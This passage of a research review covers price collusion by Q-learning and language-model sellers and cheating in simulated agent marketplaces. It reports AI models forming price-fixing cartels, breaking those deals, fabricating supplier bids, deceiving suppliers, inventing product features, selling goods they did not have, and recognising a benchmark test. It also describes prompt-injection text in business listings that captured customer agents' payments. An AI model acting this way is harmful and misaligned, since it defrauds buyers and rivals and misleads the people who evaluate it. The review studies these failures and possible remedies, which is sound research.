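The cycle depends on both sellers repricing at the same time, not on either one punishing the other. When Conjeaud and colleagues made the sellers reprice at separate times, the cycle broke down, because a seller that raised its price did so while its rival was still charging the low price.

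John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested the same weakness by changing what the software learned from each round. Their modified sellers also calculated what every other price would have earned. Short-sighted sellers then moved to competitive prices, because the calculations showed which prices would have been more profitable. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two short-sighted sellers that estimate demand from past sales also approach competitive prices in the long run, but there are repeated episodes in which both charge high prices.

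These examples lack the memory that punishment requires, so they do not directly refute Calvano's interpretation. Arnoud den Boer and co-authors did challenge it, showing that a rival's price cut followed by a recovery can occur even when the sellers' strategies are neither a punishment scheme nor best responses to each other. They argued that establishing that a high price is stable requires checking every way a seller could deviate from it.

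Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran such a check on 1,024 pairs of trained Q-learners after freezing their estimates. They first reproduced Calvano's finding. When they forced one seller to cut its price for one round, the rival lowered its price too, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But when they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. That response has no obvious role in deterring undercutting.

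The researchers traced the pattern to the frozen tables. Once learning stops, the two tables determine which pair of prices follows each of the 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation eventually led to the same final prices or the same short cycle, so prices would recover from a disturbance whatever its cause. The researchers then calculated, for each seller, the most profitable long-run plan against its partner's frozen table. On average, this plan earned 17.5 percent more than the seller was making, and in all but one pair, at least one seller could have earned more by switching to it.

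By contrast, Calvano and his co-authors had reported that both sellers responded optimally to each other in about half of the sessions, and that sellers gave up 0.2 percent of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure counts only single price changes, whereas theirs allows a seller to keep deviating. Training also explains part of the gap, since when they trained five pairs until behavior was stable, the gain from deviating fell to 10.4 percent. Calvano's group also found that after a small price cut, both sellers went lower still before recovering, which the group considered hard to explain as a mechanical return to the old price. However, frozen tables can send prices along almost any path, so this pattern fits both explanations.

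The two accounts partly overlap. Calvano's Q-learners respond to each other in ways that make a single undercut unprofitable, which is part of the definition of tacit collusion. However, these responses do not deter a rival that can plan several moves ahead. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives one set of conditions under which Q-learners keep prices high without any punishment and another under which they behave like grim triggers, so neither explanation has to cover every market.

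Buyers pay the same high price in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the high price depends on a particular pair of trained sellers, replacing one of them should disrupt it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs and didn't let them learn further, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on their scale. But the price drop may be temporary if sellers can still learn, as Calvano's re-matched sellers could, and they later raised their prices again.

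### Sellers of identical services

Much of this evidence comes from markets for differentiated products, where a seller that undercuts a rival wins only some of the rival's customers. Many services bought by software are closer to identical across sellers. Yesterday's copper price, for example, is the same figure whoever sells it, so a buyer's software can take the cheapest offer.

Bichler and colleagues simulated that kind of market. Two sellers with a cost of 0.10 chose among 21 prices up to 0.36, and the cheaper one won every buyer. The researchers tested seven standard learning methods, not including Q-learning, in all 28 possible pairings for ten million rounds each. In 25 pairings, prices ended at one of the three lowest levels, which all count as competitive by the one-round test. When both sellers used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned, prices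 reached those levels within 10,000 rounds. This supports Asker and his co-authors' explanation of why learners that don't do this can end up charging high prices.

The clearest exception was Upper Confidence Bound (UCB). This method tracks the average profit for each price, adds a bonus for prices it has seldom tried, and charges the price with the highest total. When two UCB sellers competed, the price ended 93 percent of the way from cost to the ceiling. A likely reason is that UCB makes no random choices, so two copies with the same history tend to try the same prices at the same time. As a result, neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) found that sellers whose price experiments coincide are more likely to end up with high prices, which supports this explanation.

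UCB did worse against some other methods. It ended only a quarter of the way up when paired with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method also used to train language models. Results for PPO by itself vary across studies. It moved toward competitive prices in most of Bichler and colleagues' markets, but in Frick's market it reached a profit gain of more than 80 percent in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever its rival did. Prices are therefore hard to predict from the method alone.

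### From simulated sellers to agents that sell services

In a simulation, researchers can freeze the software, force a price cut, replace one seller and run the market again, which they cannot do in a real market. This makes simulations good for showing that high prices can arise without instructions or messages, and for identifying the features that raise or lower prices. Simulations cannot show how often real sellers' agents will collude, because that depends on the software firms choose and the markets they enter.

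Some features of agent markets favor high prices. Sellers can reprice quickly and check each other's quotes for free, and several may rent the same pricing software, which could make their experiments coincide, as UCB's probably did. Easy entry makes high prices harder to sustain. Calvano and his co-authors tested a market that one seller entered and left at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 rounds. The profit gain fell below 60 percent, and undercutting became profitable in a sizable share of cases. At one round a minute, 1,000 rounds take less than 17 hours, and a new seller of web data may need little more than a server and a wallet.

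The largest gap is in the software. The survey that describes Klein's work finds little evidence that firms set prices by Q-learning. Q-learners start from a table of arbitrary estimates and need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices high. An agent built on a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about competition, price wars and undercutting, so it might keep prices high from the first day.

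## Price experiments with language-model sellers

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) provided the first evidence that language models keep prices high without any training in the market. In its experiment, GPT-4 set both sellers' prices in Calvano's two-seller market, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92.

In each round, a seller's model received its cost, its own sales and profits, and both sellers' prices for up to 100 past rounds. It also received the notes it had written the round before, because it kept no other memory between calls. It then wrote out its reasoning, updated the notes and chose a price. The instructions made long-run profit the model's top priority. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, explain how demand worked, or reveal that the rival was software.

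The researchers compared two versions of these instructions. The first added an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and added that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Each version ran 21 times for 300 rounds, far fewer than the roughly 850,000 rounds Calvano's Q-learners had needed to settle. Both produced prices above the competitive level. The second version averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about 15 percent above the competitive price. The first led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum.

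GPT-4 is now an old model, so the August 2026 version of the paper adds a rerun with GPT-5.2, using the first instructions. Prices stayed above the competitive level despite the newer model's better reasoning, with an average of $1.79 and a median of $1.72. The sellers captured about 43 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned over competitive sellers.

Buying agents can similarly move prices in their own favor. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the instructions again affected the outcome. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 percent, and the seller received nearly the full value.

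### Fear of price wars

The sellers may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an early round, replaced a seller's notes with a warning about price wars, and let it choose a price again. The warning raised its price by about 4 cents on average, while notes recommending undercutting lowered it by about as much. The test measured only a single round's price, so it shows that the notes affect prices but not how much of the overall markup they explain.

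The evidence that sellers punished each other is weaker. Under the first instructions, a seller whose rival cut its price by 10 cents cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. Under the second, it cut its price by about 0.2 cents. Unlike Calvano and his co-authors, the researchers did not force a price cut to test whether it was profitable. But they did pair a seller using the first instructions with one using the second. The second seller charged less and earned more, so any retaliation did not remove its advantage.

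### Two sellers that differ

Competing firms will often use different models, instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues tested whether such differences lower prices in the same market. Their main sellers used an open 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds. They varied the sellers' patience by giving each a discount factor in its instructions, 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for short-sighted ones. They also ran some combinations five times each with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

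| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1: price relative to competitive level | GPT-5-mini: price relative to competitive level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |
| Patient, but different model sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | +21% | not tested |
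| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | +2% | not tested |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | +8% | not tested |

The DeepSeek results mostly fit the repeated-pricing condition, because high prices held up less well when one seller had no reason to value future profits or could not see a price cut. In one run with unequal data, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The other seller tried a higher price, got no response, and then settled at $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. Unequal model size made little difference, except that the sellers took more than twice as long to settle.

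Fish and colleagues found no such effect of patience when they told sellers that profit received sooner is always preferable. Those sellers charged $1.69 on average, the same as without the instruction. Keppo's short-sighted sellers had a discount factor of zero, which makes future profit worthless. That instruction is far stronger, and few firms would give it.

Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that collusion is fragile fits their DeepSeek sellers better than their GPT-5-mini sellers. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers averaged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the market's demand formula, so many buyers leave at $2.31 that the sellers capture only about 14 percent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring over competition. Making one seller short-sighted lowered the average to $2.00, a price at which two sellers would capture about 96 percent of that extra profit. Buyers paid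 less, but mainly because the difference between the sellers corrected overpricing that had been costly to the sellers themselves.

### What the agent sees and how often it decides

Two agents built on the same model can also behave differently because of the software around them. Bichler and colleagues tested this in their market for identical services, where most standard learning methods had ended with prices near cost. In one design, the language model read the raw history of its own and its rival's prices and posted one price each round. Two such sellers kept prices high, even though either could have won the whole market by undercutting the other by the smallest step.

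In the other main design, the model worked from summaries of what its past prices had earned. Every 25 rounds it assigned a probability to each possible price, and ordinary software drew prices at random from those probabilities until the next update. Two such sellers moved toward competitive prices. When a high price failed to earn much, the model gave it a lower probability at the next update, so prices gradually fell.

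The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. Bichler and colleagues argue that raw price histories make a high-price convention easy to notice and maintain. This fits Keppo's finding that prices fall when one seller cannot see the other's history.

Pairing sellers of different designs did not reliably restore competition. In one pairing, the seller with the raw history posted a high price, and a rival that could not see this price learned how much it could charge and still win the buyers. The first seller sometimes cut its price for a few rounds to win sales, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both sellers' prices stayed well above cost. Bichler's group calls this pattern "anchor-and-harvest".

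Sellers have a reason to adopt such agents, since both designs earned more than slow-learning software by exploiting its long period of random pricing. Most of that earnings advantage disappeared against software that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned.

### More sellers and mixed models

In the repeated-pricing model, each additional seller makes high prices harder to sustain. Keppo and colleagues tested this with up to five patient DeepSeek sellers and reported prices 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. They measured all three against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers enter. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates $1.33 for four sellers in the same market, and the demand formula gives $1.37 for three and $1.31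 for five.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price in the experiment | Reported markup over $1.47 | Markup over the competitive price for that number of sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The corrected markups still fall as sellers are added beyond three, but more slowly. Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Prices among five sellers never met the test for stability in 1,000 rounds, but they stayed clearly above the competitive level. The $1.51 figure is the average of the lowest price in each run's final round, so buyers who chose another seller paid more.

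Lee kept the number of sellers at four and varied the models instead. The study used four low-cost models, one each from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. In each market, all four sellers used the same model, two sellers used each of two models, or each seller used a different model. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times for 200 rounds. The instructions were a shorter version of Fish's first set.

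In markets where every seller used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra monopoly profit, Gemini sellers 72 percent, DeepSeek sellers 24 percent and GPT sellers none. Buyers did not benefit in the GPT markets, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. For comparison, Keppo's four DeepSeek sellers would capture about 57 percent at their average price of $1.63. Four sellers are therefore enough to bring prices close to the competitive level with some models but not with others.

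Mixing models did not lower collusion on average. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini both opened and settled at the highest price. Markets that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude opened lower and followed its rivals' prices down. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in any market.

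In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that colluded. Its rivals charged a few cents less, and once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A firm that compared profits would have reason to replace Gemini with a more profitable model. That might lower prices, but the firm might choose Claude, whose single-model markets were the most collusive.

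### Sellers that can talk

In the experiments so far, sellers could communicate only through their prices. Agents in real markets can often exchange messages, which makes explicit collusion possible. Agrawal and co-authors (2025) studied this in a double auction, a market where sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Sellers that could message each other colluded more, and the tendency to collude varied by model.

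Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, gives agents much more freedom. In the simulation, each agent runs a vending machine for a year at the same location as its rivals. It starts with $500, orders stock from suppliers, sets prices and can email the other agents. The single-player version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, scores each agent on its final bank balance. The instructions tell agents to "do whatever it takes" to maximize that balance, so the test measures how they behave when pushed hard to make a profit.

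Early in 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel. In five arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price fixing. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it in the same run.

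In a simulated vending competition in July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 emailed each other under human names (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed, but Sol then charged $2.14 (Reece, 2026).

Undercutting the others by one cent could nearly triple Sol's profit. Suppose the machines sell 300 bottles a day and every customer picks the cheapest. If all the agents charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and earns $65. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 300 and earns $192. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and then matched the $2.14 price. Sol then complained to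 the simulated management and asked for a penalty. Management had an email address but never intervened. After the deal collapsed, both agents were still charging 64 cents above the wholesale price.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also used deception, fabricating supplier bids while reaching a record average balance of $11,182. Buyers gain some protection when agents break their own price agreements, but only if the agents don't agree on a new price floor the next day.

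By September the pattern had changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three newer models did not collude, though all of them deceived suppliers. They played only four arena games together, and a group that formed a cartel in a third of its games would still have about a 20 percent chance of forming none in four. The result is encouraging but not firm evidence that newer models have stopped colluding.

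Agents may also behave differently because they recognize the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes Claude Fable 5.2 recognizing the single-player version. The model recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a preset price sensitivity and base level of sales, and it treated customer complaints as possible test questions. Such an agent might collude more than it would in a real shop because no real customer is harmed, or less because it expects examiners to look for collusion.

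### Attempts at prevention

The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues added this to GPT-5-mini's instructions, the price for two patient sellers fell from $2.31 to $1.04, far below the competitive level. At that price a seller earns about a tenth of what it would earn under ordinary competition, so a firm would have good reason to delete the instruction. The price stayed near $1.44 when one seller could not see its rival's history.

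In another experiment, *Institutional AI* (2026) tested whether rules could reduce collusion between language-model sellers. It builds on earlier work by Lin and co-authors, in which two sellers of two goods chose how much to produce. Without communicating, each withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply, leaving each with a market largely to itself. *Institutional AI* used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs, with 90 runs for each set of rules. According to Lee's summary, a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion, but an outside system that enforced published rules with penalties did.

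GPT-5-mini took part in both experiments, so the choice of model alone does not explain the conflicting results, but differences between the markets may. A seller told not to collude on price can charge less, but one that has stopped selling a product may not see that as collusion. A ban on collusion may therefore work best against the most obvious kinds of coordination.

Penalties may work because they change what the agent expects to gain. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post from Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 turned down collusion as "risky and probably against the rules", and it cited possible consequences more often than ethics in its reasoning. If that reasoning influenced its choices, a similar agent would need a credible enforcer to deter it from colluding. A simulated enforcer can see every seller's output and apply a penalty at once. A real one would first have to identify the sellers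 behind anonymous wallet addresses and learn their costs.

Regulators or marketplaces could also certify pricing agents. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) proposed one possible basis, a statistical test that a regulator would apply to the data a pricing algorithm collects. No certification scheme has yet been tried on language-model sellers in a working market. The experiments suggest that it would have to cover more than the model:

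- The agent's own assurances are worth little. Asked whether it would lead a merchant to collude, GPT-4 answered Fish and colleagues that it would not.
- Its design matters. Bichler and colleagues warn that auditors must look beyond the model and the instructions to the data it receives and the way it sets prices.
- Its rivals matter too. An agent that competes against copies of itself in a test may price differently against the mix of models that Lee studied.

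A certificate would also need renewing whenever the firm changed any of these. In Fish's market, a single sentence in the instructions was enough to change prices.

Keppo and colleagues suggest policies that encourage different kinds of pricing software and limit the sharing of competitors' data. Their Q-learning results support encouraging different kinds of software, but Lee's results show that using models from different companies is not enough. Limits on data sharing would be hard to apply to x402 services, whose sellers give their prices to anyone who asks.

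### Many sellers and free entry

None of these posted-price experiments had more than five sellers, and no seller could enter or leave. A market for web data may have dozens of sellers, and a new one can open within a day. Lee's demand formula shows why this should make high prices harder to keep. Suppose four sellers all charge the monopoly price of $2.05 and a fifth enters at $1.50. Until the others respond, the entrant earns about 58 percent more than each of them did before, and their profits fall by almost two-thirds. If the entrant matched their price instead, it would earn 16 percent less than each of them did before. Undercutting looks especially attractive against a seller like Gemini, which seldom responded.

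Entry does not guarantee low prices, though. A new seller might use the same model as the others and copy their price. More firms would then share the profit, but buyers would pay as much as before. A new seller also needs buyers to notice its offer. If comparing sellers costs an agent more than the purchase itself, the agent will rarely compare them, so a new seller may wait a long time for its first customers.

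The simulated buyers are another weakness, because their choices follow a fixed formula. Real buying agents could respond to a high price by comparing more offers, bargaining or switching sellers. They could also have predictable weaknesses. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited biases in AI shopping agents. This left buyers worse off, even though the platforms and sellers had no agreement to do so.

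The cost of running the models may favor competition in the cheapest services. Lee's Claude sellers wrote an average of 112 tokens per decision, which cost about 0.06 cents at list prices, not counting the tokens they read. A seller with one cent of revenue per decision would spend at least 6 percent of it on pricing. It would save money by updating prices less often, and in Bichler and colleagues' market, the design with less frequent updates moved toward competitive prices. A seller with thousands of sales a minute could easily afford a new decision every minute.

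The evidence therefore applies most directly to specialized services with two to four sellers who stay in the market and can see each other's prices. The experiments have not tested a commodity market with fifty sellers, and they give little reason to expect monopoly prices there. They also leave out bankruptcy, so they cannot show what happens when sellers cut prices too far. Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers settled at $1.05, five cents above the cost of a unit, and a firm with fixed costs might not survive on that margin.

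## Cheating and price collapse in simulated agent marketplaces

In the price experiments, buyers knew what they were getting and chose by a fixed formula. Other researchers have simulated whole marketplaces where agents on both sides search, negotiate, pay and often rate each other. Sellers in these markets can lie about quality as well as raise prices, and buyers can choose badly.

### Hidden quality and false identities

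In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of secondhand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Suppose a reliable data feed costs 6 cents to supply and is worth 10 cents to a buyer, while an unreliable one costs 1 cent and is worth 2. Buyers can't tell them apart and know only that 40 percent are reliable. The average feed is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 cents, so nobody will pay more than that. Suppliers of reliable feeds would lose money at this price, so they leave, and buyers will then pay at most 2 cents for the unreliable feeds that remain. No reliable feeds are sold, even though each would have created 4 cents of value. An x402 buyer is open to this problem because it pays before it sees the data.

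Ratings can help, but only if a bad record stays with the seller that earned it. One party can avoid a bad record by using Sybil identities, which are many accounts that it presents as independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose many identities vouch for one another, so that another agent checking its record sees a popular, well-reviewed business.

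Rating manipulation already happens on ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries where AI agents list themselves and rate each other. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found suspected Sybil feedback (ratings from multiple accounts controlled by one party) on 81 percent of the validly registered Ethereum agents that offered a service. Among those that also had other feedback, removing the suspect ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements in which a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

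A cheat can also abandon an account with a bad record and open another. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when this pays. Suppose an established seller earns $10 a day, and a new account earns nothing for 20 days before it catches up. Cheating costs the seller $200 in lost profit, so it pays only if the seller can take more than that at once. If a new account catches up in two days, the threshold falls to $20. A good reputation doesn't always make cheating less attractive, because it also brings in more business and so gives the seller more to steal. Requiring a deposit that sellers lose if they cheat would deter cheating, but it would also make honest work more expensive.

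Another defense is to give less weight to ratings from strangers. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by the chains of past payments that link it to a buyer's own trusted network. In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20 percent of what those buyers had spent in total. This made the ratings about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method based on what similar buyers had chosen.

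### The advantage of answering first

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market at Microsoft to test how well agents choose. Customer agents received requests, such as one for crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. They searched a directory, messaged businesses, received offers and paid for one. Business agents knew their own menus, prices and amenities but not the customers' budgets. The researchers ran one market for Mexican restaurants and another for building contractors.

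A purchase had value to the customer only if it met every requirement. That value was twice the average price of the items, and the customer's benefit was the value minus the price paid. For a meal with an average price of $10, paying $9 at the right restaurant gave a benefit of $11, while paying $9 at the wrong one gave a loss of $9. Welfare was the sum of these benefits and losses across all customers. When the researchers gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse.

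Every model strongly favored the first offer it received. Customer agents accepted it 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that answer first, but in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of only 4.5. The order of the search results mattered much less. The stronger models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the results.

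Taking the first offer saves time and does harm only when a better offer is still on its way. A business would then gain more from a faster server than from a better product, and a cheaper rival that answered second might sell nothing. High prices would therefore be easier to sustain than the price experiments suggest, because buyers in those experiments always saw every price. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, checks a model for a bias toward the first offer before measuring the model's preferences on price, quality and brand.

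The first offer can also influence the price. In the trading experiments in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents made opening offers close to the first offer from the other side of the market, although nothing required them to.

Customers did worse when their agents had more restaurants to choose from. Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants. Welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable restaurants and accept their early offers.

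Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so they did not flood sellers with requests for quotes, which was the earlier worry about buyers' agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged every business it saw but chose no better. All the models are now more than a year old, and the agents had no chance to learn from earlier purchases. A newer agent, or one that always waited for three offers, might do much better.

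### Lies that buyers believe

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could win customers by deception. They gave some businesses false credentials, fake reviews, or warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Other businesses' descriptions contained prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the agent reading it. The researchers used one such text to order customer agents to choose that restaurant, and a stronger version to announce an emergency at all the others.

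| Customer agent's model | False credentials, reviews and warnings | Text posing as instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | Payments to the deceptive business rose | Often captured all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Payments rose, especially for false credentials and reviews | Often captured all payments |

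In the earlier test, the researchers wrote the deceptive text themselves, so it measures how well buyers resist lies, not how often sellers tell them. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let language-model sellers write their own listings for products from real brand catalogs. Each seller saw some of a product's features and could add more. Its instructions told it to be honest but also pressed it to win sales or keep up with rivals. Across four models, 63 to 80 percent of the added features had no support in the product's record. None of the six wordings of the honesty instruction worked reliably on every model.

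Yang and colleagues showed language-model buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features. Llama 3.3 70B almost always chose the padded listing, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at least 95 percent of the time. Gemini had mostly resisted the false credentials in Bansal and colleagues' market, but an invented feature, such as a jacket being waterproof, looks ordinary. A buyer that can't check such claims has little reason to prefer the shorter listing, which leaves honest sellers at a disadvantage.

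### One cheat behind many accounts

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested Sybil sellers. Twelve seller accounts offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled up to nine of the accounts and sold only poor cars, each worth $5,000, which it advertised as better ones. It wrote the listings in different styles so that they would look independent. Buyers rated each purchase, and a seller's score was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the score of one of its accounts fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that account with a new one that started at 0.8.

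Buyers avoided most of the fraud. With three false accounts, the deceiver took less than 5 percent of sales revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17 percent, depending on the buyers' model. Buyers also made fewer bids when there were nine false accounts, about six a round compared with ten when there were three. This fits Akerlof's argument that hidden quality reduces honest trade as well, but the drop may simply reflect that only three honest sellers were left.

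Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the deceiver's accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers did not use this difference consistently. A rule against buying from anyone with a score of 0.8 or less would have blocked every new false account, but it would also have shut out honest newcomers who started with the same score.

Karten and colleagues then gave buyers longer instructions, which listed normal price ranges for each quality level and told buyers to compare the price, description and rating. When the deceiver had six false accounts and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, the instructions cut the deceiver's revenue share by about 30 percent, and the buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good results. This added little, raising the model's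 detection rate from 88 to 92 percent.

### Deals for goods that do not exist

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace for second-hand goods in which agents could both buy and sell, using items and prices from real eBay listings. In each of three markets, 100 agents running on one model traded for 30 simulated days. The researchers then ran copies of each market for another week, with one of five tested models controlling 20 agents. Those agents received either ordinary instructions, extra sales targets and deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders. This gave 45 continuations, one for each combination of market, model and instructions.

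Under the ordinary instructions, agents were to sell only what they owned and describe it truthfully. Even so, 15.4 percent of the tested sellers' agreed deals were completed sales of items that were unavailable or worse than described. When agents were told to exploit others, the share rose to 33.4 percent.

| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Orders to exploit others |
| --- | --- | --- |
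| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

The two columns measure different problems. Under ordinary instructions, sellers seldom exaggerated an item's condition or listed things they didn't own. They mostly promised one item to several buyers, which the platform allowed because it did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Reserving items at that point could prevent many of these failures. Overpromising also matters less for data, which a seller can copy for every buyer, than for computing time, which it can sell only once.

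The second column shows what a dishonest principal could get an agent to do. GPT-5.4 tried to overstate an item's condition 677 times, compared with twice under ordinary instructions. The newer GPT-5.5 tried only three times, but five models are too few to show that newer ones are harder to misuse.

Deadlines raised the rate of attempts to promise an item twice only from about 4.9 to 5.6 per 100 deals. The number of attempts rose more sharply, from 71 to 107, but the agents also agreed to more deals, 1,921 instead of 1,457.

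In the simulation, tested agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 when ordered to exploit others. Most of the increase came from selling goods they never had. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings as if buyers had inspected the items and refused any that were missing or misdescribed. The averages fell to $17.65 and $18.18, so inspection would have removed nearly all of the extra profit from cheating.

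The simulated buyers couldn't protect themselves in this way because the inspection tool did not check the actual item. In 1,407 of the 1,422 deals that the recalculation rejected, the tool had shown the buyer a quality that matched the seller's claim. Buyers usually acted on a warning when they got one. In 38 deals under the exploitation orders, the tool returned a lower quality than advertised, and buyers canceled 31 of them. The percentages depend heavily on this faulty tool, and the researchers ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once. They warn against reading the results as fraud rates for a live platform.

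### Penalties and seller warranties

Platforms can also try to make lying unprofitable. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for platforms that see complaints but can't check the products. A seller's reputation *r* runs from 0 to 1, and in each round it falls by

*c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the complaint rate and *c* sets the overall severity. The platform ignores complaints up to the level *τ*, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The researchers set *τ* at about 0.075, so a seller with complaints on 5 percent of sales loses nothing. They also assumed that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully and so report fewer of their lies. To make up for this, they set *λ* at about 3.6, which makes a given excess of complaints cost a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with none.

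Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 91 percent under a flat penalty. But the penalty alone barely changed what dishonest sellers wrote. They invented fewer features only when their own software also reminded them to reconsider the possible cause each time their score fell. With a lasting version of this reminder, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points in the two worst models, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. A platform can impose the penalty, but the reminder runs in the seller's software, where a dishonest principal could delete it.

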